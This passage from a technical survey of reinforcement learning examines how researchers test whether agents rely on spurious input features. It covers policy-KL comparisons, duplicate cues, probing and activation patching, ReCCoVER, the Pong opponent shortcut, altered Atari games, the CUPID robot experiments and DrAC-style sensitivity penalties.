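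The hidden layer may also encode information that the output layer doesn't use. Suppose hidden unit $h_1$ encodes the location, $h_2$ encodes the key bit, and the logit gap is $3h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$. Flipping the key bit then changes $h_2$ but not the action probabilities. A real network has plenty of room for such unused information. With 64 units in the last hidden layer and two actions, the policy depends on only one weighted sum of the 64 values, so they can change in 63 independent directions without affecting the policy.

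A network might keep the key bit in its hidden layer because it also uses that layer to estimate values, or because later training never removed the bit. If the bit is still there when the agent has to relearn the task, adjusting the output weights may be enough to restore the correct behaviour. Otherwise, the earlier layers have to change as well.

When the softmax is saturated, the difference between action distributions can be close to zero, but not exactly zero, even though the key bit changes the logits, as when it lowers a logit gap from 20 to 15. Comparing the logits reveals this change, but it doesn't help when the output weight on the key is zero, because then the logits don't change either.

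### Duplicate cues

A policy can depend heavily on information that appears in several places in the input, yet its action probabilities can stay the same when an experimenter changes only one of them. Suppose the input contains three copies of a bit, and the agent moves right with probability 0.95 if most of them are 1 and with probability 0.05 otherwise. If all three copies start out equal, flipping one doesn't change the majority, so the action probabilities stay the same.

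| Copies of the bit | Probability of moving right | Policy KL from the original input |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (original) | 0.95 | |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 2.65 |

By symmetry, flipping any one copy gives zero, so an experimenter who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the agent used none of them.

Policy confounding creates duplicates of this kind. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent takes a different route for each of the two signals, so after five moves the stack contains the signal once and five locations that each reveal it. Flipping the signal bit does not change those locations.

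An agent that relies on its current location would therefore produce zero divergence, but so would one that relies on the direction of its first turn. The two should behave differently after slipping on the ice, because the second agent still has its first turn in the stack and could head for the correct goal. The fall in the PPO agents' returns suggests that they relied on their current location, but the map alone can't show this.

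Flipping several cues together can expose duplicates, but the number of combinations grows quickly:

| Number of cues | Single flips | Pairs | Triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 4,060 | About 1.07 billion |

Changing two cues at a time is enough to detect an agent that follows the majority of three cues, but detecting one that follows the majority of nine requires changing five at once. An agent that follows a cue as long as one copy is intact won't respond until every copy has changed. The number of queries also grows with the number of inputs. Testing all combinations of ten cues on 800 recorded inputs would take about 818,000 queries, which is feasible for a small network, but testing all combinations of 30 cues is not.

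Flipping all the suspected duplicates at once needs fewer queries. If the policy changes, the experimenter can put the cues in order and flip only the first half. The resulting policy must differ from the policy for the original input, the policy for the fully flipped input, or both, so the policy changes within at least one half of the sequence. Repeatedly halving a section where the policy changes finds a cue that changes it once the cues before it have been flipped. For ten cues, this takes at most four queries after the full flip. In the majority example, the search finds the second copy only because of the order of the cues, so the result doesn't show that the second copy matters more than the others.

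Joint flips can also miss variables the agent relies on. If an agent moves right when two bits match and left otherwise, flipping either bit changes its action, but flipping both does not. The test therefore needs both single and joint flips.

The result also depends on which variables are changed together. In the Frozen T-Maze, flipping the signal and every location turns one route into the other, so the agent's actions change because its current location has changed. A more useful test changes the signal and the earlier locations but keeps the current location, with a legal path connecting the earlier locations to it. Recorded episodes can suggest which variables to group, since variables that almost always predict each other under the agent's policy are likely duplicates.

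### High divergence doesn't make a variable causal

In Watch the Time, an agent can choose its moves by the clock. Suppose it moves up with probability 0.95 at time step 10 and 0.05 at time step 9. Changing the clock from 10 to 9 then gives a policy KL of 2.65 nats. Taking the key from an agent gives the same KL if its probability of moving right falls from 0.95 to 0.05. The divergences are identical even though only the key affects a reward, because the formula includes neither the reward function nor the transition function.

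The experimenter has to learn from the environment which variables govern rewards and transitions. Jong and Stone raise this difficulty in slides on when an agent should ignore a feature. One answer from earlier work is that the agent may ignore a feature if the states share the same abstract one-step model, but checking this requires the true model of the environment.

With a simulator, an experimenter can set a variable to each of its values, try every action, and record the reward and the next state. Looking only at the immediate reward is not enough, because a variable may affect only later rewards, as the key bit does in the middle of the Key2Door corridor. The following procedure deals with this:

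1. List the variables that affect the reward.
2. Add any variable that affects the next value of a variable already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

In Key2Door, the reward depends on the location and the key, and their next values depend only on those two variables and the action, so the list contains both. In Watch the Time, the reward depends on the location, and the next location depends only on the current one and the action. The clock is not on the list because it affects only its own next value. A representation that keeps the listed variables meets Suau's two conditions, though it may keep more than necessary in some states.

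This procedure requires separate variables, which an image doesn't provide. In *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a model to separate noisy observations into state and noise. The state has to account for the rewards and predict its own future. These conditions concern the environment rather than a particular policy's behavior, so they are closer to Suau's definition than policy KL is.

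The model learns from recorded data. If an agent in Key2Door always had the key when it reached location 6, a model that ignored the key there would still fit the recordings. Cao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that its conditions hold for every observation and action, which such recordings can't establish.

### Good actions require less than good predictions

An experimenter who knows which variables govern rewards and transitions still can't expect a good policy to respond to all of them in every state. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified state abstractions (another term for state representations) by what two states must have in common before an agent may treat them as the same. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their five classes. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes the results for Q-learning shown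 in the last column of the table. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience.

| Class | What grouped states must share | Result of Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reward for each action and the probability of moving to each group | Finds an optimal policy |
| $Q^\pi$ | The value of each action under every policy | Finds an optimal policy |
| $Q^*$ | The value of each action under the best policy | Finds an optimal policy |
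| $a^*$ | The best action and its value | May not settle on fixed values, but the action it ranks highest is optimal |
| $\pi^*$ | The best action | Can settle on a worse policy |

The requirements get weaker down the table, so any abstraction that meets one also meets those below it. Suau and colleagues compare their Markov state representation to the model class in the top row.

An agent can still act optimally with an abstraction from the bottom row, because all the states in a group have the same best action. Finding that policy by estimating values is difficult, since a group may mix states whose values are very different. This explains how *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* can list the loss in value for this class as zero and also report that the class does not always preserve the optimal policy. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search for a policy directly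 may still work.

One example is a gridworld with four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Besides moving around, the agent can raise the counter at a cost of 1, or raise the colour at a cost of 1 plus the current colour number. A representation needs X, Y and the colour to preserve the value of every action. It needs only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, and only X to preserve the best action alone.

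The colour affects a reward, so a causal state representation must include it, but the best action never depends on it. If an experimenter changes the colour and finds a policy KL of zero, the agent may be behaving perfectly.

In Key2Door, an even simpler case, the best move depends only on whether the agent has the key, so an agent could discard its location, keep only the key bit, and act optimally throughout the corridor, even if someone started it at location 6 without the key.

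An agent that represents whether it has the key but not its own location would have a high policy KL for the key at every location and zero policy KL for location. Its representation would not be Markov, because moving right with the key earns +1 at location 6 and −0.01 at location 3. An agent that represents both variables but doesn't use its location to choose a move could have the same policy KL.

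An experimenter who knows the best actions can use policy KL to check whether the policy distinguishes states that require different moves. This is the property in the bottom row, while Suau's definition of "causal" requires the one in the top row. If an agent passes this test and also moves in the right direction, that is good evidence that it won't repeat the mistake at location 6, but it doesn't show that the agent has a causal state representation.

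The weaker property is enough if the agent only needs to act well in the existing corridor, but the stronger one is useful when the task changes. If the door moved to location 4, an agent that had kept only the key bit would have to learn to use its location again.

### What the critic holds

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values. They can share hidden layers or use separate networks. Suau applies his theory to the representation used by the value function, but his maps measure the actor's output. The maps therefore can't show whether the critic represents a variable that doesn't affect the actor's output.

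In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined how the two representations differ. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, with the actor and critic either sharing layers or using separate networks. After training each agent on 200 levels of a game, they estimated the mutual information between its hidden values and four quantities. The table shows how each estimate changed for PPO when the networks were separate instead of shared.

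| What the hidden values carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from the current state onward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The hidden values at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The actor specialized in information about actions, while the critic specialized in information about levels and how states follow one another. The actor's hidden values contained about 52% of the information about the level that was available in its observations, compared with about 88% for the critic.

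Garcin and colleagues found that the actor gained information about returns, which a separate actor does not need to predict, because its observations contained more of that information. The critic influenced which states the agent visited, and the actor extracted about the same share of the available information as before.

They explain the specialization with the example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line. The ideal actor needs only two hidden values, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The ideal critic must distinguish states by how many parts remain, because that determines the expected return. Changing the number of remaining parts would therefore change the critic's representation but give a policy KL of zero with an ideal actor.

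The example also shows how an agent can misuse a variable that governs transitions. An actor that has memorized its training levels might identify a level by its three parts and reject the triangle because it was defective in that level. Changing the number of parts would then give a high policy KL. The number of parts would count as causal because it governs when the episode ends, but it shouldn't affect whether the agent accepts a triangle. The experimenter has to know the best actions as well as the rules of the environment to decide whether a response is correct.

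Garcin and colleagues also prove that a representation is Markov under a policy if it preserves all the information about actions and successive states measured in the last two rows of the table. With separate networks, the actor scored higher on one of these two measures and lower on the other, and the critic did the opposite. They infer that neither network inherently benefits from a Markov representation. They also found no significant correlation between the sum of the two measures and performance.

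This result challenges the idea that good agents need causal state representations, but it doesn't refute Suau's account of policy confounding. That account concerns unvisited states in the original environment, whereas Procgen tests agents on new levels. The researchers also calculated mutual information from the agents' own episodes, which rarely include the states that policy confounding concerns.

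Their results show that an actor and a critic can hold very different information, so a test of the policy will probably miss some of what the critic holds. They didn't measure policy KL or test individual variables such as a key, so this evidence is indirect. One could easily add a direct test to Suau's procedure by giving the critic the same pair of inputs and comparing its value estimates. For an optimal Key2Door agent with the key, an accurate critic would estimate 1 at location 6 and about 0.94 at location 3, even if the policy were the same at both.

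### Looking inside the network

An experimenter with access to the hidden values can check for information that doesn't show up in the action probabilities. Garcin and colleagues mention several studies that used linear probes on reinforcement learning agents, but say relatively little work has gone into understanding learned representations. Two other methods, amnesic probing and activation patching, change the hidden values and measure the effect.

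A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a variable from a weighted sum of hidden values. If it predicts the key bit accurately on new examples, the layer contains the key bit in an easily readable form. The probe would succeed in the earlier example where $h_2$ held the key bit but had an output weight of zero. A probe can therefore detect information that policy KL misses, but its success doesn't show that the policy uses that information.

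Policy confounding can easily make a probe's accuracy misleading. Suppose an agent in the Frozen T-Maze takes separate routes for the two signals, and its representation keeps only its location. A probe trained on ordinary episodes can predict the signal perfectly, because the location reveals it. Testing the probe on pairs of inputs with the same location but different signals exposes the problem. The hidden values are identical within each pair, so the probe gets exactly one of the two right and its accuracy falls to 50%. Running the same kind of probe on an untrained network also provides a useful baseline, since such a network's hidden values often preserve much of the input.

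Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe has found and checks whether the output changes. For a probe with weights $w$ and hidden values $h$ centred on zero, one step of the removal is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

The experimenter trains a new probe on the altered values and repeats the removal until no linear probe does better than chance. The remaining layers then compute the action probabilities from the altered values. Suppose a hidden unit is +1 with the key and −1 without it, and the logit gap is four times this value. With the key, the agent moves right with probability 0.98. Removing the information reduces this probability to 0.5, a divergence of about 0.60 nats.

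This method can remove duplicated information. If three hidden units hold the same bit, their values rise and fall together, so a probe that weights them equally finds the shared direction, and one step removes all three copies. But it can also remove correlated information. In the Frozen T-Maze agent that keeps only its location, removing everything that predicts the signal on ordinary episodes also removes the difference between the two routes. The agent's moves may then change even though it never used the signal. Paired inputs help here too, as does a control that removes the same number of random directions. The method may also miss information that a linear probe can't detect.

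In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on both observations in a pair, replaces some of the hidden values for $x$ with those for $x'$, and lets the remaining layers compute the action probabilities. Replacing the whole layer gives exactly $\pi(\cdot \mid x')$, so the resulting divergence is the ordinary policy KL. Replacing individual units shows which parts of the network contribute to that divergence.

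Patching can reveal influences that cancel out. Suppose two hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both hold the key bit, and the logit gap is $2 + 3h_1 - 3h_2$. Flipping the key leaves the gap at 2, so the policy KL is zero. Patching only $h_1$ from 1 to 0 lowers the gap to −1 and the probability of moving right from 0.88 to 0.27. But no real input to this network would make the two units disagree, so the result shows how the network computes its output, not how the agent would behave. Patching one unit at a time can also miss information that another unit duplicates, just as flipping one input bit can miss information duplicated elsewhere in the input.

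A probe on paired inputs at the top right cell could show whether the Frozen T-Maze agents' hidden layers still held the signal after their policies had stopped responding to it. The table compares what this test and the other methods can show.

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy KL with one variable changed | The policy responds to the variable in this context, and its representation separates the pair | The representation may hold the variable without using it here, or a duplicate may hide its influence |
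| Policy KL with several variables changed together | The policy responds to something in the group | Changes within the group may cancel out, or the group may omit a duplicate |
| Difference between the critic's value estimates | The critic's representation separates the pair | The two inputs may have the same value, or the critic may hold information that it doesn't use |
| Linear probe on paired inputs | The layer holds the variable in a linearly readable form | The layer may hold it in another form |
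| Amnesic probing with controls | The policy depends on the removed information, which may include more than the variable | The policy may use a form of the variable that the probes missed |
| Activation patching | The patched units can change the policy | Other units may carry the same information |
| Changing the variable in the simulator | The variable governs a reward or transition | It may matter in states or with actions that the experimenter didn't try |

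## Testing for spurious features in games, imitation learning and robots

Researchers have tested whether agents rely on spurious features in video games, traffic simulations and robot tasks. They usually change the environment and measure how much the agent's return falls, and some also retrain the agent without the suspect feature. These tests can show that a spurious feature harms performance, which policy KL can't. But they give less detail about where the agent relies on the feature, because they compare returns or success rates instead of action distributions.

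### Earlier cases

Song and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted particular features, such as the timer in Sonic. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh found poor returns when agents started from states taken from other agents, but those states differed from familiar ones in many ways at once, so the returns don't identify a particular variable.

In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) trace a related problem, causal confusion, to 2019 work by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program trained on recordings of the driver might learn to brake when the light is on, which is useless once the program has to decide for itself when to brake.

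De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of the input features, which let them compare policies that relied on different features. They assumed the same subset was correct in every state. Gajcin and Dusparic object that a feature can be useful in one situation and misleading in another. In their example, a medical system decides who needs urgent care. Arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, so the system may learn to treat it as a reason for urgent care and send a patient with a minor arm injury to the emergency room. The system should disregard arm pain in a patient with a heart attack, but it needs that information to treat an arm injury.

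### How ReCCoVER works

ReCCoVER is an algorithm for finding states where an agent relies on a harmful correlation. It has six steps:

1. Find the critical states, where the agent's expected return is higher than in any state it can reach in one move. These are usually moments just before a reward.
2. Train a second network, using DQN, to act on different subsets of the features. Each episode uses one subset, chosen at random. The network receives zeros in place of the other features, along with a list of which features are present.
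3. Start the environment in a critical state, but with one feature set to a different value. Keep this altered environment only if its starting state is rare in the agent's own experience.
4. Run the original policy from there for a few steps, then do the same with the policy for each subset.
5. Flag the state if one of the subset policies earns much more than the original.
6. Examine the flagged cases by hand, decide which features the agent should use in that part of the environment, and retrain it.

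In step 3, the novelty of a state that occurred $n$ times in the agent's recorded experience is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1 if it never occurred. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, so they kept only states that the agent had visited at most once, since two visits give 0.71.

A common objection to tests based on returns is that the agent's return may fall because the altered task is impossible. If an experimenter moves the goal somewhere unreachable, for example, every policy's return falls. The comparison in step 5 addresses this objection, because a subset policy that succeeds shows that the altered task is still possible.

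### A taxi and a traffic light

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on agents with faults they had planted. In one task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger and drive to one of four destinations. The agent observes the taxi's coordinates, the passenger's location, the destination and a "passenger descriptor" that is highly correlated with the destination. The researchers randomized the destination feature during training, so the agent learned to use the descriptor instead.

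ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tested an average of 8.81 altered versions of each. It flagged the four states in which the taxi had reached a destination and was about to drop off the passenger. When the destination feature was changed in those states, the agent did badly, while a policy without access to that feature did much better. ReCCoVER didn't flag any state in which the taxi was about to pick up a passenger, because the destination doesn't matter yet.

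Policy KL alone could not have made this distinction. The agent ignores the destination, so changing that feature should give a divergence near zero at both the pick-up and the drop-off, even though ignoring it is correct at the pick-up and a serious fault at the drop-off. An experimenter using policy KL would have to know the best action in each state to tell the two cases apart, whereas ReCCoVER uses the returns.

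But the agent uses the descriptor to steer, so changing it would probably give a high policy KL throughout the drive to the destination. ReCCoVER doesn't examine most of the states on that drive because they aren't critical.

In the other task, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. It loses 1 point for every step and 10 for running a red light. Gajcin and Dusparic trained an agent to follow the car ahead and ignore the light, which works as long as that car obeys the rules. ReCCoVER found two critical states, tested 14 altered versions of each, and flagged only the version in which the agent faces a red light and the other car drives on. There the agent ran the light, while a policy that couldn't observe the other car's action stopped.

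That policy would be unsafe for the whole drive, because the agent can't reliably avoid a collision without knowing what the other car is doing. The researchers therefore trained a new agent to ignore the other car's action only at a red light. ReCCoVER detected no confusion in this agent or in a corrected taxi agent. But the researchers had also changed the training environment so that the other car sometimes ran red lights, and this more varied experience may account for part of the improvement.

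### What ReCCoVER costs and can miss

The final comparison of returns takes little compute. In the taxi task, five policies each ran for three steps in about 141 altered environments, or roughly 2,100 moves in total. Training the subset policies takes more, because each additional feature doubles the number of possible subsets, from 32 with five features to more than a million with 20. Gajcin and Dusparic selected 4 subsets for the taxi task and 3 of a possible 64 for the traffic task. Policy KL requires no additional training.

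The subset policies may also share the original agent's fault. If they learn from equally narrow experience, even a policy that receives the key bit may stop using it. ReCCoVER can't flag a state unless at least one subset policy does better there than the original agent.

ReCCoVER's result also depends on how many steps the test runs. Suppose an experimenter applied it to Key2Door by starting the agent at location 6 without the key, with the corridor otherwise following its normal rules. An agent that ignores the key moves right and gets a return of 0. A correct agent needs 13 moves to fetch the key and reach the door, and its undiscounted return is 0.88. If the test stopped after three steps, as in the taxi task, the correct agent's return would be −0.03, slightly worse than the faulty agent's. Policy KL doesn't have this problem because it compares the choice of move rather than the return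 that follows.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe their work as exploratory. They knew in advance which faults ReCCoVER should find, so their results show that it can detect such faults but not how often it would miss unknown ones or raise false alarms.

### Following the opponent in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a fault in Pong that nobody had planted. In this Atari game, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball.

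The researchers noticed this in an agent that uses a decision tree to choose its moves from named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The scores of both the tree-based agents and ordinary neural networks trained on screen images fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

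They then trained new agents without any information about the opponent. These agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. This shows that a policy relying on the ball was available all along, which neither the fall in scores nor a high policy KL could have shown.

Hiding the opponent produces screens that the original agents had never seen, which might explain part of the fall in their scores. Another version of the game reduces this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested six kinds of agent on this version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). Five went from winning to losing heavily. For example, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. The score of the sixth, IMPALA, which trains on experience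 from many copies of the game at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

The opponent's position isn't entirely spurious. It helps determine whether the opponent will return the next shot, so an agent may have good reason to use it when aiming. The mistake is using it to infer where the ball is. A policy KL test would need to concentrate on states where this inference makes a difference, such as when the ball is approaching the agent. Unlike in policy confounding, the correlation comes from how the game controls the opponent rather than from the agent's own habits.

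### Altered Atari games

The altered version of Pong comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues made them by changing values in the game's memory, and most are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table shows some of the agents' average scores in the original and altered versions.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
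|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 to −15 | 18 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 to 0 | 31 to 8 | 33 to 35 |
| Boxing: the player is red | 92 to −2 | 99 to −1 | 94 to −3 |
| Breakout: all the bricks are red | 123 to 144 | 391 to 413 | 303 to 247 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 123 to 4 | 391 to 4 | 303 to 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 to 19 | 13,525 to 0 | 6,244 to 0 |

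Blüml and colleagues interpret falls like these as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. This is convincing for Pong, where the earlier experiments had already identified the shortcut, but some other falls have different explanations.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a joey. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents can earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes the agents' main source of points. Their scores of zero show that they had not learned to rescue the joey, but this is because the reward encouraged the wrong goal, not because they relied on a misleading cue.

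Recolouring the player in Boxing doesn't change the rules, so the fall shows that the agents depend on a feature that should not matter. An agent might be unable to find the player on the screen, or it might find the player but respond badly to the new colour. Comparing action distributions for the same scene in both colours would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that can't find the player should choose its moves without regard to the player's position, which the experimenter could test by moving the player in the recoloured scene and measuring policy KL again.

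It's also unclear why IMPALA coped better with some changes. Blüml and colleagues suggest its training method helps and note that it used a more elaborate network than the other agents. But according to their appendix, PPO used an IMPALA-style network too. If so, the network alone probably doesn't prevent the problem, since PPO still collapsed in Pong.

To check that the altered games weren't simply harder, the researchers recruited 128 people (134 according to another passage in the paper). Each person practised one of 15 games in its original form for 10 to 15 minutes, then played that version for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 minutes. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

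This is good evidence that most of the altered games are playable and no harder for people. The comparison of how people and agents adapt is less fair, because people could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the researchers gave the agents no further training. People also always played the altered version last, when they had practiced the most.

### Replacing shortcuts with noise

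*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports a more controlled experiment in CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers added eight spurious variables that hint at the best action during training but become noise in the test. They compared a PPO agent that received all twelve variables with one that received only the original four.

| Version of the task | Variables received | Return with hints | Return with noise |
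|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All 12 | 416 | 15 |
| Standard | Original 4 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | All 12 | 460 | 23 |
| Longer pole | Original 4 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | All 12 | 490 | 14 |
| Heavier pole | Original 4 | 346 | 347 |

The agents with twelve variables clearly relied on the hints, and in two versions the agent without them did better while the hints still worked. With the heavier pole, however, removing the hints lowered the return in the training conditions by 144 points. The researchers summarize each result by how much of the gap between training and test returns the agent without hints avoids, which is 99.8% for the heavier pole. This figure leaves out the lower training return.

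All eight hints turned into noise at the same time, so the returns don't show which hints the agent relied on or at which pole positions. Policy KL could show this if the experimenter changed the hints separately and together while keeping the original four variables fixed. For the agent that receives only those four variables, the divergence would be zero because the hints never enter its network.

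The experiment shows well what retraining can add, since the second agent proves that four variables are enough for a perfect return in the standard task. But the researchers knew which variables were spurious because they had added them. In an ordinary task, an experimenter would have to identify the spurious variables first.

### A robot and a bookshelf

*CUPID* (2025) describes a test on a real robot arm that learned by imitation to take a target book from a shelf. The arm should pull the book out horizontally if nothing is on top of it, and vertically if another book is, since a horizontal pull would make the other book fall. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls were more common with a white background and vertical pulls with a different one.

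The researchers tested the robot with a white background and varied the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). It often pulled horizontally even though a book was on top, which suggests it was responding to the background.

They then estimated which demonstrations were responsible for the failures. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \left.\frac{dJ(\pi_\theta)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}$$

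where $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the policy's expected return and $\epsilon$ is a small amount of extra weight on that demonstration during training. A negative value means that more weight on the demonstration would lower the return. Retraining the policy for every demonstration would take too long, so the method estimates the influence from recorded attempts. It works out which demonstrations made the robot's actions more likely, then takes into account whether each attempt succeeded.

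The demonstrations with the worst influence were mainly horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers filtered out half of the demonstrations and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%), up from 11. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 16 to 64 percentage points.

The result shows that the original demonstrations contained enough information to train a better policy. It is weaker evidence about the background, because the researchers kept it white throughout the test. They didn't show the robot the same arrangement of books against both backgrounds, which would have isolated the effect of the colour. They also chose which demonstrations to remove using the original robot's attempts, so the retrained robot might be less successful with other backgrounds.

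A policy KL test would be harder here than in a gridworld because the robot uses a diffusion policy. This kind of policy generates an action by gradually refining random noise, so it doesn't output a list of action probabilities. An experimenter could instead generate, say, 100 actions for each background and compare the proportion of horizontal pulls.

Another experiment in *CUPID* shows a limit of any test that compares observations. The robot had to tuck a bin under another object, either by sliding it or picking it up. For the test, the researchers changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot had learned mainly from demonstrations of sliding and failed every time. After filtering and retraining, it succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. The change in weight was invisible until the robot acted, so the initial observations of the two bins would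 look the same and the policy KL between them would be zero.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same robot experiments together with Sentinel, a monitor that checks for inconsistent behaviour during a task. Sentinel compares the distributions of actions planned at successive moments to predict failure, but it doesn't change one variable to find out what the robot relies on.

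The same comparison could test robots that take written instructions. The experimenter would keep the camera image fixed and change "pick up the cup" to "pick up the plate". A divergence near zero would mean that the change in instruction had little or no effect on the robot's next action. The test is fair only if the image shows both objects and the two instructions call for different next actions.

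### How the tests fit together

The studies differ in what they changed and what they compared:

| Study | What changed | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Suau and colleagues; Suau | One variable in the input, and separately the environment | Action distributions and returns |
| Lan and colleagues | The starting state | Returns |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | One feature in a critical state | Returns of the original policy and policies with fewer features |
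| Delfosse and colleagues | The opponent's visibility or movement | Scores before and after retraining without the opponent |
| Blüml and colleagues | Colours, objects and rules in Atari games | Scores in the original and altered games |
| *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* | Eight hints, replaced with noise | Returns of agents trained with and without the hints |
| *CUPID* | The set of demonstrations | Success rates before and after retraining |

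Only Suau and his colleagues measured a divergence between action distributions for paired observations, so the other studies don't test whether policy KL works in larger environments. They do show that the problem it is meant to detect occurs there.

Policy KL is the most precise way to locate reliance on a feature, because it gives a separate result for each state. It can also find reliance that has not yet caused a failure. But a large divergence may be harmless, as when an agent uses a signal to choose between equally short routes.

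A fall in return shows that something about the change hurts the agent, but not which decisions went wrong, because the return combines the effects of many decisions. Small effects can also accumulate. If a changed feature alters only one move in fifty, there is an 87% chance that it alters at least one move in a 100-move game, and in some games a single wrong move is enough to lose.

Retraining can show that the agent could have done better with different features or data, but a poor result doesn't prove that it couldn't have, since training may have gone badly. The new policy may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the feature. In the Bookshelf task, for example, removing half of the demonstrations changed more than the link between the background and the movement.

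Pong would be a good game for trying all these tests on the same agents. An experimenter could take states where the ball is approaching the agent, move the opponent's paddle in the simulator without moving the ball, and measure policy KL. If reliance on the opponent explains the losses, the agents with the highest divergences should lose the most points when the opponent stops moving, and IMPALA should have a relatively low divergence. An agent trained without seeing the opponent would provide a baseline. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast, easily modified version of the Atari games, already includes opponents that stop, move at random or stand in a different position.

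## Training a policy to be less or more sensitive to an input

A researcher who finds that an agent relies on the wrong variable, or ignores the right one, can add the divergence to the training objective. For an observation pair $x$ and $x'$, the objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

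where $J_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual objective and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A negative $\lambda$ penalizes the policy for responding to the difference between the two inputs, and a positive $\lambda$ rewards it. In Watch the Time, a pair that differs only in the clock calls for a negative $\lambda$. In Key2Door, the key bit at location 6 calls for a positive one. A negative $\lambda$ there would train the agent to make the same mistake that policy confounding causes.

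### Penalizing sensitivity

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to ignore irrelevant details of the screen. They transform each observation $s$ by cropping, rotating or recolouring it, for example. The result is $f(s, \nu)$, where $\nu$ stands for random settings such as the position of the crop. Their method, DrAC, adds one penalty for the policy and one for the value estimate $V$:

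$$G_\pi = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s,\nu))\big), \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2$$

$$J_{\mathrm{DrAC}} = J_{\mathrm{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V)$$

An older method, RAD, trains on the transformed screens. This causes a problem in PPO, which divides an action's current probability by its probability when the agent took it. RAD computes the current probability from the transformed screen and the earlier one from the original, so the ratio can differ from 1 before the policy has changed. DrAC avoids this by using the transformed screens only in the penalties.

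The table shows average scores on new levels of the 16 Procgen games, as a percentage of PPO's score. Except in the last row, each method with transformations used the best transformation for each game.

| Training method | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 |
| Transformed screens without penalties (RAD) | 131.3 |
| Policy penalty only | 126.6 |
| Value penalty only | 115.4 |
| Both penalties (DrAC) | 138.1 |
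| Both penalties, transformation picked at random for each update | 103.4 |

DrAC scored about 7 points higher than RAD, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either score, and the policy penalty alone did no better than RAD. The choice of transformation mattered much more, since picking it at random removed almost all of the gain.

The penalties make sense only if the transformation leaves the best action and its value unchanged. Mirroring a picture of the Key2Door corridor would violate this, because it swaps left and right while the penalty pushes the agent to make the same move in both pictures. The researcher therefore has to decide which differences are irrelevant when choosing the transformation, and the choice isn't always obvious. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but recolouring worked best in one and a random image filter in the other.

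### How much return a small divergence protects

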